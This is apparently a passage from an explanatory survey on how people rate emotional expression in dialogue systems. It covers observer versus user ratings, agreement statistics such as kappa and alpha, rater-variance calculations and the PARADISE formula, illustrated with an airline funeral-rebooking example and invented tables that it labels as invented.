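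There is a further difficulty in comparing systems over several turns, because each system's replies lead the user to say different things. Lee and colleagues kept the user's side fixed. They gave each system the opening of a human conversation and collected its reply, then gave it a longer stretch of the same conversation and collected the next one. This way every system faces identical messages. But the user in the transcript is always answering the original human listener, so a tactless reply never has any consequences. (They scored these replies with automatic measures, though human raters could use the same set-up.)

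### Letting the user do the rating

Observers may also misjudge how much a problem matters to someone. *iEval* (Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu, 2022) gives the example of a hotel guest who complains about a cold room. An observer who likes cool rooms may underestimate how serious the complaint is, and would then presumably think a brief apology is enough. In the iEval method, the person who talks to the chatbot also rates it.

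In one study, 240 online workers in the United States talked to each of four chatbots twice, once about a happy scenario and once about an unhappy one. In each conversation, the worker played a person from EmpatheticDialogues whose first message was already written. The workers rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 on how polite, empathetic, likable and repetitive it was and how much sense it made. They then sorted the four into "Bad", "Okay" and "Good", with ties allowed.

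Workers preferred one chatbot, MEED, in happy scenarios and another, Plain, in unhappy ones. MEED asked more questions than Plain in the unhappy conversations, and many of its questions were generic. In a conversation about looking forward to a new recipe book, "What kind of dish is it?" came across as interest. In another, about being terrified by shootings nearby, the chatbot asked "What kind of guns?" and then a second question about the type of gun, and the worker replied, "What does that matter?"

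Svikhnushina and colleagues suggest that people in distress want attention to their feelings and prefer a safe, bland reply to a question that leads away from those feelings. This explanation is only plausible, because they inferred it from reading the logs and Plain's replies about guns were hardly better. But the reversal was statistically significant, and averaging both kinds of scenario would have hidden it. An airline should likewise examine ratings for cancelled flights and holiday bookings separately.

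The overall ranking mostly reflected coherence. In a statistical model that predicted the ranking from the five ratings, the rating for making sense had a coefficient of 1.01, compared with 0.35 for empathy. The chatbots were weak by today's standards, and empathy might matter more among systems that all make sense.

The method only partly solves the problem of annotators judging emotions they don't feel. The workers took part in the conversations as users, but they were acting out the emotions. Someone pretending to be on the way to a funeral may be more patient with a long condolence than a traveller who might really miss the funeral.

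### A score or a choice

People use rating scales differently, so one annotator's 4 may be another's 3. This matters much less when the same annotator compares two replies side by side. But comparing every pair among *n* replies takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgements, which is 6 for the four funeral replies and 276 for the 24 candidates in the protocol of Vanel and colleagues. They chose ratings partly because it is hard to add a new system to an old set of comparisons. Sorting chatbots into three groups, as in iEval, is a compromise, but the result still depends on which chatbots a person happened to try.

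A single overall choice also doesn't show why an annotator made it. In *ES4R*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for a separate choice on each quality. Three researchers compared replies from the paper's voice system, ES4R, with those of other systems in 100 dialogues. They judged the text on topic, recognition of the user's emotion, specificity, practical advice and depth of empathy.

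Against OpenS2S, an earlier empathetic voice system, ES4R won between 56 and 61 percent of the judgements on each of the five qualities and lost 9 or 10 percent. ES4R may have been better on all five by about the same amount, or raters who liked a reply may have favoured it on every question, in which case the five results mostly reflect a single overall preference.

About a third of the judgements were ties. Under the written criteria for depth of empathy, a tie can mean that both replies show it equally or that both are insufficient. A tie between B and C could therefore mean that both condolences suit the traveller or that neither does. If annotators also marked each reply "acceptable" or "unacceptable", the two cases could be separated with little extra work.

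### Judging a voice

In speech, the words and the delivery can each fit or fail to fit. For example, "I'm sorry for your loss" in a bright sales voice might be worse than saying nothing. Gao and colleagues had evaluators compare the audio separately for speech quality, emotional consistency with the context, and expressed empathy. ES4R beat OpenS2S in 47.8, 61.2 and 68.4 percent of these judgements respectively, so the evaluators distinguished a pleasant voice from an expressive one. The empathy criterion also rules out sounding "exaggerated or insincere", so unlike most such questions, it sets an upper limit on how much emotion is appropriate.

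Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Sympatheia*, used a single rating of emotional appropriateness instead. Sympatheia is a voice assistant that can take a separate signal about the user's emotion, for instance from a camera. To test this, the researchers played listeners a spoken question in a neutral voice and told them what the user was supposedly feeling. The listeners then heard replies from seven systems in random order and rated each from 1 to 5. There were 20 listeners with six questions each, which gives 840 ratings, or 120 per system:

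| System | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sympatheia | 3.86 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.32 | 1.35 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.95 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.56 | 1.55 |
| OpenS2S | 2.42 | 1.36 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 2.23 | 1.37 |
| OSUM-EChat | 2.18 | 1.28 |

Using neutral speech was a sensible way to test whether the systems used the extra emotion signal they were given. If the user had sounded angry, a system could have detected that from the voice instead. All seven systems received the emotion in some form, Sympatheia as two numbers and the others as a sentence such as "The user is angry."

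The instructions to listeners make the scores harder to interpret as emotional fit. To score highly, a reply had to acknowledge specifically how the user felt and adjust its tone and content. Being kind, polite or helpful was not enough. The researchers had generated Sympatheia's training replies with a prompt to acknowledge emotions "explicitly and warmly", except when the user was neutral, so the listeners were largely checking whether the system did what the researchers had trained it to do. That is a fair test of control, but interpreting the scores as emotional fit means assuming that users want their emotions acknowledged aloud.

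The results for individual emotions show where this assumption fails. Sympatheia averaged 4.71 when the stated emotion was anger and 4.57 when it was tiredness, but its lowest score, 2.71, came when the user was neutral. It was trained to give neutral users a plain, friendly answer with no comment on feelings, which is probably what most people want. Listeners who followed the instructions may have marked these replies down for not acknowledging a feeling, even though there was none to acknowledge. With only about ten ratings per emotion, chance may account for some of the gap. But most messages to a booking system are neutral, so an airline that used these instructions could penalise its system for answering normally.

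The set-up also leaves out whether the user chose to reveal the emotion, which affects whether a reply fits. If a traveller asks for a new flight in a calm voice and a camera detects sadness, the reply "I can hear how sad you are" might match the label and still be intrusive, because the traveller had chosen not to mention being sad. Listeners who see the label beside the question are less likely to notice the intrusion.

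### A rating guide for the funeral replies

None of these schemes has raters judge the kind, strength and timing of an emotion separately. A guide for the four funeral replies could do so as follows. Raters read the conversation up to and including the reply, and judge the reply as a message from an airline to this traveller at that moment. They don't see what happens next, because learning that a date is wrong would affect how they judge the condolence.

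1. **Kind.** Which emotion does the reply express, if any? Does it suit what the traveller has said? (Suitable, unsuitable, or none expressed.)
2. **Strength.** How much emotion does the reply express for this situation? (−2 far too little, −1 slightly too little, 0 about right, +1 slightly too much, +2 far too much.)
3. **Timing.** When does the emotion come? (Too early, at a suitable moment, too late, or none expressed.)
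4. **Reason.** Which words most affected the answers?

The strength question applies even when a reply expresses nothing, since silence may be about right. Someone else checks the booking against the record, so that raters don't have to combine the two judgements. One rater's answers might look like this:

| Reply | Kind | Strength | Timing | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right flight, no condolence | None expressed | −1 | None expressed | Correct |
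| B: one sentence, right flight | Sympathy, suitable | 0 | Suitable moment | Correct |
| C: a paragraph, right flight | Sympathy, suitable | +2 | Suitable moment | Correct |
| D: one sentence, wrong day | Sympathy, suitable | 0 | Suitable moment | Wrong |

Another rater might give B a −1 and C a 0. The guide doesn't settle that disagreement, but it shows that the two raters agree on the kind and timing of the emotion and differ only on its strength. The airline should therefore look at the spread of the strength ratings as well as their average, since a +2 and a −2 average to 0, which would look perfect.

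## How reliable are the ratings?

Suppose two raters use the guide above on reply C, which gives the right flight and a paragraph of condolence. One marks its strength +2, far too much, and the other marks it 0. They may use the scale differently, if the first gives extreme marks to anything slightly off and the second saves them for serious failures. They may perceive the reply differently, if one reads the paragraph as sorrow and the other reads it as company boilerplate. Or they may disagree about how much sorrow an airline's software should express.

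Worked examples of each mark can help raters use the scale consistently, and clearer definitions can help with differences in perception. But when raters disagree because their norms differ, training them to give C the same mark improves the agreement figure while the airline's customers still disagree.

Vanel and colleagues gave their three annotators shared reference materials and a practice round of ten contexts. They warn that personal and cultural experience may still have affected how the annotators perceived emotion. All three were women with similar degrees who worked as conversation analysts, so they may agree with one another more readily than three customers would.

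### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the usual statistic for two raters who sort things into categories. It compares the agreement they reached with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here are invented answers from two raters who each judged whether the emotion in 100 replies was appropriate:

| | Rater 2: appropriate | Rater 2: inappropriate | Total |
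|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: appropriate | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Rater 1: inappropriate | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 + 8 = 88 of the 100 replies, so the observed agreement is 0.88. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each rater kept the same share of "appropriate" answers but assigned them at random. Both would then say "appropriate" for 0.85 × 0.87 of the replies and "inappropriate" for 0.15 × 0.13, a total of about 0.76. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.50.

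If each rater had instead called half the replies appropriate and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.76. Some statisticians consider it a flaw that kappa depends on how common each answer is. But an airline mostly wants to find the inappropriate replies, and of the 20 replies in the table that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only 8. The 88 percent figure doesn't show this, so it makes sense to publish the whole table.

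In the customer-service annotation by Xu and Jiang, two raters judged each conversation. They agreed 90.23 percent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.615, which Xu and Jiang call moderate. Turning the formula around gives the chance agreement that these figures imply:

(0.9023 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) ≈ 0.75

This is only an illustration, because both figures are averages over many judgements. But 75 percent is plausible, since many of the labels were rare. Both raters saw an expression of sympathy in only 175 of the 1,833 messages, and a clarification in only 60. If two people each answered "yes" to a random tenth of the messages, they would agree on about 82 percent of them by chance.

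The average kappa also combines easy and hard questions. Whether the member of staff requested contact information is nearly a matter of fact. For another question, the rater must imagine being the customer and decide whether the member of staff "sympathized with my feelings properly". If kappa were 0.67 for each of the 16 questions about intentions and 0.40 for each of the four about perceived empathy, the average would still be about 0.62. Relying on the sympathy ratings therefore requires the kappa for that question alone.

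Ordinary kappa also doesn't account for how far apart two ratings are on a graded scale, so it treats ratings of 4 and 5 as no better a match than ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha works with any number of raters, missing ratings and graded scales, where a larger gap between two ratings counts as a larger disagreement. It can also compare lists, which is why Vanel and colleagues used it to measure how closely the annotators' lists of replies that passed the first filter matched. Alpha averaged 0.51 across the three pairs of annotators, so they disagreed about half as much as they would have by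 chance.

Vanel and colleagues call an alpha of 0.51 "very satisfactory" and point to SODA, a large collection of generated dialogues, where 74 annotators reached only 0.25. This comparison is weak support because three trained colleagues should find it easier to agree than 74 people, and the annotators of the two datasets weren't answering the same question. An alpha of 0.51 is low by the standard of Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the statistic. He suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions down to about 0.67.

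A fixed threshold for alpha may be too strict for measuring how often each model's replies pass the filter, though. The filter covered 300 contexts, and if the annotators' errors are mostly random, they largely cancel out across that many. An alpha of 0.51 is much less reassuring for judging whether a particular reply should have passed.

Two annotators' top-three picks had 1.6 replies in common on average. That is better than chance, since random picks from nine surviving replies would have one in common on average, but nearly half of each person's favourites were missing from the other's list. Vanel and colleagues also report an average similarity of about 0.97 between the lists of surviving replies, which is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.51.

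More importantly, the 0.51 is for relevance, so it can't show whether the annotators agreed about emotion. Nearly all the ratings of emotional tone were at the top of the scale, and in such cases alpha can be low even when annotators usually agree. Suppose two annotators rate 50 replies from 1 to 3. Both give a 3 to 46 of them, and for each of the other four, one gives a 3 and the other a 2. They agree on 92 percent of the replies, but alpha is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. The annotators may both be judging carefully, but alpha is low because their ratings contain almost no information about which replies are better.

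### Scores vary more than rankings

People may score the same reply quite differently and still agree on which of two replies is more empathic. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They mainly studied whether training language models to be warm makes them less accurate, but they also needed human ratings to check automatic measures of empathy.

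GPT-4o wrote two replies to each of about 1,000 messages, one that acknowledged the user's feelings and one that was more detached. The two were similar in length and practical content. A smaller model added a short neutral reply. For example, one user had packed all the kitchen utensils before a move and had no fork for a takeaway. The empathic reply began by saying how frustrating this was, while the detached one began "These things happen to everyone." Both suggested chopsticks or asking a neighbour.

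Participants rated single replies for empathy from 1 to 5, and each reply got three to five ratings. Participants differed greatly in both the average and the spread of their ratings. But they generally rated the empathic replies higher than the detached or neutral ones, so Shi and colleagues based their benchmark on the ranking of the replies instead of the scores.

The evidence that the replies have a stable ranking is indirect. No participant rated two replies to the same message, so the ranking comes from comparing the median ratings of different groups of people. It doesn't show how often one person who saw both replies would rank them the same way. The researchers also wrote the replies to differ in empathy, and an automatic check confirmed the difference before anyone rated them. Replies from two versions of an airline's system would usually differ much less, and with three to five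 ratings per reply, one unusually strict participant could reverse their ranking.

Automatic measures of empathy, including language-model judges, also had trouble with close pairs. They matched the human order for only 51 to 61 percent of the pairs with similar length and content. When the alternative was the short neutral reply, the language-model judges matched the human order for about 99 percent of pairs. The automatic measures may be poor at subtle distinctions, but the human order may also be less certain for the close pairs.

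If order is steadier than scores, this favours pairwise tests. Suppose three people rate the empathy of replies B and C:

| | Reply B | Reply C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Middling rater | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Generous rater | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The three raters' empathy scores for B range from 1 to 4, but each rater scores C one point higher than B. If the strict rater had scored only C and the generous rater only B, B would have scored two points higher than C.

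When researchers need scores, they can account for differences between raters by modeling each rating as the sum of the system's quality, the rater's strictness, the dialogue's difficulty and residual error. The model estimates each rater's strictness from all of their ratings and adjusts for it. This works best when every rater judges every system. If each system has its own raters, the model can't separate their strictness from the system's quality, and the comparison can be fair only if many raters are randomly assigned to each system.

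The order in which raters see the replies can also affect their scores. Braggaar and colleagues warn that raters get tired and that the first few items can become the reference point for the rest. Someone who starts with C's long paragraph may find B curt. Randomizing the order for each rater stops one system from benefiting every time, though it doesn't remove the effect.

Even a consistent ranking doesn't show whether either reply is good enough. For example, the strict rater above prefers C but gives it only a 2. Asking raters whether each reply is acceptable would set a minimum standard, but it would also bring back the differences in strictness and norms that ranking avoided.

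### Users and observers

Whether to ask users or observers depends partly on which errors an evaluator can tolerate:

| | User | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how the user felt | Yes, though memory fades | No, has to infer it from the words |
| Several people can rate the same conversation | No | Yes |
| Knows the outcome | Usually, or believes they do | Only if the evaluator shows it |
| Likely source of bias | Who chooses to answer, and whether the task went well | Own norms, and no stake in the result |

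Each conversation has only one user, so researchers can't calculate kappa for user ratings. They can still check internal consistency and test–retest reliability, but a consistent user may have been unusually strict. Researchers can calculate agreement between observers who rate the same conversation, but those observers could all mistake an annoyed traveller's flat "ok thanks" after reply C for gratitude.

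Xu and Jiang used observers to judge perceived empathy and acknowledge that a third party may not do this perfectly. They add that direct customer feedback also has limitations, such as response bias. For example, customers who are very angry or very pleased may be more likely to answer a survey, so the average may not represent the majority who don't respond.

The outcome of a conversation affects how users judge the system's emotional expression. A traveller rebooking a flight to a funeral may remember the whole exchange as kind if they got the last seat, but the same condolence as hollow if they didn't. Evaluators can hide the outcome from observers, but users already know it. Asking users during the conversation would help, and Braggaar and colleagues describe studies in which people said what they were thinking as they used a system. This captures reactions before the outcome is known,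 although people can't put every thought into words, and few would think aloud while rebooking a flight in distress.

Braggaar and colleagues also suggest asking people what they expect before they use the system, which very few of the studies they reviewed did. Differing expectations could explain some of the disagreement among users. A traveller who expects a bare menu of flights may find one sentence of condolence considerate, while another who expects a human-like conversation may find the same sentence cold.

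It makes sense to collect ratings from both observers and users for at least some conversations. If observers rate a system's condolences highly but the users who received them don't, the observers are probably missing something that adding more observers won't correct.

### Telling raters that software wrote the reply

As in the earlier experiment with mental-health messages, ratings can fall when people believe that software wrote the words, though the evidence is mixed.

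To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the words, researchers can collect replies written by people and by software, then tell half the raters of each kind that a person wrote them and the other half that software did. Comparing the ratings by stated author measures the effect of the label, and comparing them by true author measures the effect of the words. A study that labels every reply correctly can't separate the two effects.

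For an airline, hiding the AI label from raters would mean measuring the wrong thing, because customers usually know or soon work out that they are talking to software. Raters could also miss credibility fallacies, since a claim to have lost a parent may seem touching to someone who believes a person wrote it. Xu and Jiang, whose raters judged messages from human staff, warn that their findings may differ for conversations with AI.

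Braggaar and colleagues recommend hiding from raters which version of a system wrote each reply, since people who recognise the researchers' own system may rate it higher to please them. Raters can still know that software wrote every reply. Vanel and colleagues also hid which reply a person had written. That was reasonable for comparing the wording of the replies, but customers might rate the same words lower.

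### How many raters and dialogues?

Random differences between raters matter less as the number of ratings grows, but it matters where the extra ratings come from. Suppose an airline wants to estimate the average rating of its system on a scale from 1 to 5. Every rater judges every dialogue, and the ratings vary for three reasons, with these invented variances:

- Raters differ in strictness: 0.25.
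- Dialogues differ in quality: 0.40.
- A particular rater reacts unusually to a particular dialogue, or makes a slip: 0.60.

For *R* raters and *D* dialogues, the variance of the overall average is

0.25 / *R* + 0.40 / *D* + 0.60 / (*R* × *D*)

The square root of this is the standard error, and the true average should usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate:

| Raters | Dialogues | Total ratings | Margin of error |
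|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | ±0.55 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | ±0.46 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | ±0.32 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | ±0.29 |

Giving the same five people ten times as many dialogues barely narrows the margin, because the average still reflects how strict those five are. With 20 raters and 50 dialogues, the airline gets the same number of ratings, 1,000, and a much smaller margin. Treating the 1,000 ratings from five people as independent would suggest a margin of about ±0.07, which is far too small.

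The ratings are more reliable for comparing two versions of the system when the same raters score both on the same customer requests. A strict rater marks both versions down, so strictness doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Personal preferences for one version do affect it, so an airline still needs many raters to find out how common each preference is.

An airline can estimate the three variances from a small pilot study before paying for the full one. The calculation assumes that the raters and dialogues are representative. If all fifty raters are students, the study gives a precise estimate of students' opinions, which may differ from those of the airline's other customers.

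### When the disagreement is real

In *Evaluating Subjective Feedback for Internet of Things Dialogues*, Gordon, Georgila and colleagues studied requests to a home assistant, such as turning off a washing machine or turning up a speaker. Linguists wrote the dialogues, and 199 online raters ranked them in sets of five and explained each ranking in their own words.

Raters broadly agreed about failures. In their comments, 151 raters mentioned misunderstandings, and none liked them. Many also disliked it when the system stayed silent, often calling it rude. They disagreed about style. Some laughed at phrases such as "Roger that" and "mission complete" and enjoyed them, while roughly as many disliked such phrases and wanted the system to be more formal. Personality came up in comments from 27 raters and formality in comments from 28. Most of those who mentioned words like "obviously" took them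 as back talk, but the words appealed to a few people who liked a sarcastic system.

Most raters mentioned neither personality nor formality, so these counts don't show how the whole group would divide. The raters also only observed the dialogues, which were invented. But the two camps probably disagreed about what is appropriate rather than about what they perceived, since anyone can see that "Roger that" is informal.

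Raters' comments did not always match their rankings either. Raters often praised the system for confirming what they had asked for or what it had done. But in the sets where they mentioned pleasantness, the top-ranked dialogues averaged 0.25 questions such as "Do you want me to turn on the kitchen light?", compared with 0.37 in the bottom-ranked ones. People may like being told that the light is on without wanting to be asked for approval first.

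Averaging is suitable when raters differ only in strictness, since everyone puts the replies in the same order. It becomes misleading when groups put them in opposite orders. These are invented ratings of emotional fit from two equally large groups of customers:

| | Reply B (one sentence) | Reply C (a paragraph) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Group 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Everyone | 3.75 | 3.5 |

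If the airline relied on the overall average, it would send B to everyone, although half its customers rate C 1.5 points higher. Adding more raters would only make the averages of 3.75 and 3.5 more precise. Kappa would be low, and a researcher might respond by discarding the raters who disagreed with the majority. That would remove the evidence that the second group exists.

To check that such a split is more than noise, the airline could show the same people new pairs of short and long condolences. If those who preferred the long version prefer it again, their preference is stable. The airline should also choose which groups to compare before looking at the ratings, because anyone who divides customers in enough ways will find some difference by chance.

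Comparisons between cultures need the same care. The comparison of PETS scores in China and among English speakers couldn't show whether the two groups had different norms or used the scale differently. Having people in each country rank the same replies would help, because different norms can change the order while a general habit of giving high marks doesn't. Vanel and colleagues used dialogues that mainly represent the social customs of the English-speaking world, and they say there is too little suitable data for them to generalise to other cultures. Country is also a crude guide to what people want, since two travellers from the same city may want quite different condolences.

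An average rating can hide a few disastrous conversations, as well as differences between groups. Five disastrous conversations in 1,000 will hardly change the average. Braggaar and colleagues cite Ehud Reiter, a researcher in language generation, who questions whether average performance reflects what users experience. The airline should therefore read its lowest-rated conversations, including those that only one rater disliked.

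Gordon and colleagues suggest building separate models for direct and conversational styles and matching the style to the user's preference. An airline that did this would also have to change its ratings. It would ask customers who prefer the direct style to rate the direct version, and separately check how often the system gives each customer the style they prefer.

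## How do social ratings relate to task achievement?

An airline with reliable social ratings still has to decide how to interpret them alongside its booking records. One early and influential method, *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), combines the measures in a single formula. It was designed to compare spoken dialogue systems. One train timetable system of the time asked callers to confirm each detail and got more requests right, while another checked details in passing and had calls about half as long. Nobody could say whether the higher success or the shorter calls mattered more, so *PARADISE* used users' satisfaction to determine this.

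Their formula is

performance = α × N(task success) − Σ *wᵢ* × N(*costᵢ*)

Kappa, the agreement statistic from the previous section, measures task success by comparing the details that the user and the system exchanged, such as the departure city and time, with the correct ones. Costs are anything the designer wants less of, such as seconds, turns or "repairs", which are utterances used to sort out a misunderstanding. N normalises each measure by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that success and seconds are on the same scale. A linear regression finds the weights α and *wᵢ* that best predict the satisfaction ratings users gave in a survey. Evaluators can then use these weights to estimate satisfaction for new conversations without surveying users.

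Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data from 16 users. The regression gave a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to repairs, which together accounted for 92 percent of the variation in satisfaction. The cautious system had the higher average task success, 0.83 against 0.66, but needed 27 repairs per call against about 10. Its performance score was −0.44 and the quicker system's was 0.44, a difference just short of statistical significance. These results aren't evidence about real callers, but they show that the formula can give a higher score to the system that gets the task right less often. That might be reasonable for timetable enquiries but would be much harder to accept for someone travelling to a funeral.

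### The funeral replies in the formula

Suppose an airline has run the regression on earlier conversations and found a weight of 0.5 for task success and 0.3 for time. In those conversations, success averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and time averaged 80 seconds with a standard deviation of 20. These are invented scores for the four replies:

| Reply | Task success | Seconds | Normalised success | Normalised time | Performance |
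|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right flight, no condolence | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.80 |
| B: one sentence, right flight | 1.0 | 64 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.74 |
| C: a paragraph, right flight | 1.0 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| D: one sentence, wrong day | 0.6 | 64 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.26 |

For B, the sum is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.3 × (−0.8) = 0.74. The formula sensibly ranks D last. But a condolence affects the score only through the seconds it takes to read, so A must score higher than B however much the traveller appreciated the condolence. The satisfaction ratings used to fit the weights may reflect some of that appreciation, but because the regression has no term for the condolence, it either leaves the appreciation unexplained or attributes it to another term.

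PARADISE allows extra terms, including subjective ones. The airline could add the strength mark from the earlier rating guide as a cost, measured as each reply's distance from "about right": 1 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D. If this cost has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.3, and the other weights stay the same, the scores become 0.80 for A, 1.04 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.04 for D. B now comes first, which many people would think right. But D scores almost as high as C, although D's traveller misses the funeral.

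This happens because the formula adds its terms, so a well-judged condolence can offset a wrong date in the total score. Walker and colleagues added the terms because success and costs seemed to contribute independently, but they noted that interaction terms might be needed in light of later data. With an interaction term, the condolence could count for less when the booking is wrong.

The task measure treats all correct solutions alike, although Walker and colleagues would have liked to give more credit for an express train than for a local one. They also warned against applying one system's weights to another. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a test of this with systems for email, voice dialling and train schedules, in which predictions were much better for the train system than for voice dialling. The formula also could not distinguish between groups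 of users. If half of an airline's customers like long condolences and half dislike them, the regression may give condolences a weight near zero. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

### What goes with satisfaction in customer support

In the study of human customer-support staff described earlier, Xu and Jiang also looked at how closely each social quality followed satisfaction. The 16 intents came from a researcher who read 100 conversations to work out what staff messages do:

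- asking for contact information, for details or for confirmation
- showing awareness of the problem, or describing it back to the customer
- expressing sympathy, reassurance or an apology
- answering a question, or clearing up a misunderstanding
- explaining why the problem happened, or why staff could not solve it
- reporting an action, or telling the customer what to do
- offering a tentative solution, or sending the customer to someone else

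The raters judged one message from each chat for its intents and four perceived qualities. They also estimated how satisfied they would have been with the whole conversation if they had been the customer. The correlations below measure how similarly two sets of ratings rank the chats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Perceived quality | What the rater would believe as the customer | Correlation with satisfaction |
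|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The agent was enthusiastic to help me | 0.410 |
| Understanding | The agent understood my problem or request accurately | 0.396 |
| Sympathy | The agent sympathised with my feelings properly | 0.099 |
| Helpfulness | The agent helped me effectively | 0.580 |

The intents gave a similar picture:

| Intent of the message | Satisfaction with it | Satisfaction without it | Significant? |
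|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why the problem happened | 4.00 | 3.73 | Yes |
| Answer a question | 3.92 | 3.73 | Yes |
| Reassure | 3.84 | 3.72 | Yes |
| Express sympathy | 3.82 | 3.74 | No |
| Apologise | 3.69 | 3.75 | No |
| Explain why staff could not solve the problem | 3.56 | 3.75 | Yes |

Perceived sympathy rose from 3.04 to 3.48 when the system expressed sympathy, but satisfaction hardly changed. These data don't support the conclusion that sympathy is pleasant but useless.

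The 0.08 difference in satisfaction narrowly misses significance. The published standard errors imply a plausible range of about zero to 0.16, and the upper end is larger than the significant gap for reassurance. Only 175 messages expressed sympathy, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

The sympathy ratings also barely varied. Among the 1,658 messages without an expression of sympathy, the standard error implies a standard deviation of less than about 0.2 points, so nearly every message must have received a 3, "neither agree nor disagree". A rating that is almost always the same can't correlate strongly with anything. The figure of 0.099 may be low partly because these staff seldom showed enough sympathy for its effect to be detected.

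Staff probably also express sympathy more often when something has gone wrong. Xu and Jiang's own example of the intent begins "I am sorry that your refund was denied". Here are invented figures for a company where sympathy raises satisfaction by 0.4 points in every kind of chat:

| | Staff expressed sympathy | Staff did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that went badly | 3.2 (80 chats) | 2.8 (20 chats) |
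| Chats that went well | 4.2 (20 chats) | 3.8 (80 chats) |
| All chats | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Overall, the chats with sympathy have lower satisfaction because most of them were already going badly. To find out how sympathy affects satisfaction, a company would have to vary it at random among customers with similar problems.

Finally, the raters judged a single message from conversations that averaged 41 messages. One kind message among 41 could matter to a customer but have little influence on a rating of the whole chat. The results still suggest that observers' estimates of satisfaction followed practical help much more closely than sympathy. But the observers were reading ordinary support chats between people, and probably few of those chats involved anything like a funeral.

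### The halo effect

The same raters judged helpfulness and satisfaction, so their general impression of a chat could have raised or lowered both ratings, a bias called the halo effect. This may explain some of the 0.580 correlation between helpfulness and satisfaction. Some may also come from the wording, since "the agent helped me effectively" is already close to a statement of satisfaction. But the halo effect can't have been overwhelming, or it would have raised the correlation for sympathy too.

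An airline could measure the halo effect with replies B and D, which contain the same condolence. It would show B to half the raters and D to the other half, tell them whether the date was right, and ask how empathic the condolence was. If B averaged 4.3 and D 3.1, the task outcome would account for the 1.2-point difference.

Some of that difference would be justified. A rater may reasonably find a condolence hollow if the system then books the wrong day, because the error shows that the system didn't understand what the traveller needed. Asking raters a narrower question, such as "Did the system acknowledge the death?", helps to separate justified differences from mistakes. The correct answer is the same for B and D, so if the raters' answers differ, the outcome has distorted their judgement.

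The halo effect can also work in the other direction, when a kind tone makes people think the system did the task better than it did. So it's safer to measure task achievement from the database than to ask the person who rated the condolence.

### When the two measures move together, and when they don't

Feng and colleagues built LUSTER, a system that recognises the user's emotion, chooses an emotional stance for its reply, and learns from rewards for both task success and positive emotion in a simulated user. After each conversation with LUSTER, paid participants gave the sentiment rating described earlier and answered yes or no to whether the system had found what they wanted, provided all the information and supplied a reference number for any booking.

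| System | Users who reported success | Average sentiment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop, an older system built from separate modules | 82.6% | 3.86 |
| LUSTER without its emotional components | 87.8% | 4.05 |
| LUSTER | 90.9% | 4.22 |

Success and sentiment rise together, so users may have been happier only because more of them completed their tasks. A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Adding the emotional components raised reported success by 3.1 percentage points. If users who reported success rated their sentiment two points higher than those who didn't, that increase would raise average sentiment by 0.031 × 2, or about 0.06. The actual rise was 0.17. The rest could come from how the system behaved, or it could be chance, since Feng and colleagues don't report a significant difference between these two versions.

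In the logs, LUSTER asked clarifying questions in 72.7 percent of conversations, compared with 53.1 percent for the version without emotional components, and closed warmly in 22.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent. Apologies were only slightly more common. Part of the better sentiment may therefore come from the system checking what people wanted, which is as much a practical improvement as a social one. But it could also ask too many questions. After one user wrote "ok cool thanks!", LUSTER asked where they were departing from and what day they wanted to travel.

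The success figures are also based only on users' beliefs. A traveller who received reply D could honestly answer "yes" to every question, because the wrong flight also comes with a reference number. In simulations, where a program judged success, LUSTER completed 58.0 percent of its tasks. The gap between 58 and 91 percent is a good reason to check the bookings, but it doesn't measure users' overconfidence, because the simulations had different conditions, including a program that sometimes misread the system's replies.

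When Alibaba introduced an AI system for customer service, customers' ratings fell without a clear change in task success. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes the August 2024 experiment, which covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats on the shopping site Taobao. Alibaba randomly assigned some workers to supervise the AI system, which handled standard requests, while the others handled every chat themselves. In chats simple enough for the AI system, introducing it lowered ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale and shortened chats by about a sixth. The best available measure of task success was the share of customers who came back within seven days about the same problem. That share did not change significantly in the main analysis, but an hour-by-hour analysis found a significant rise of 2.5 percentage points.

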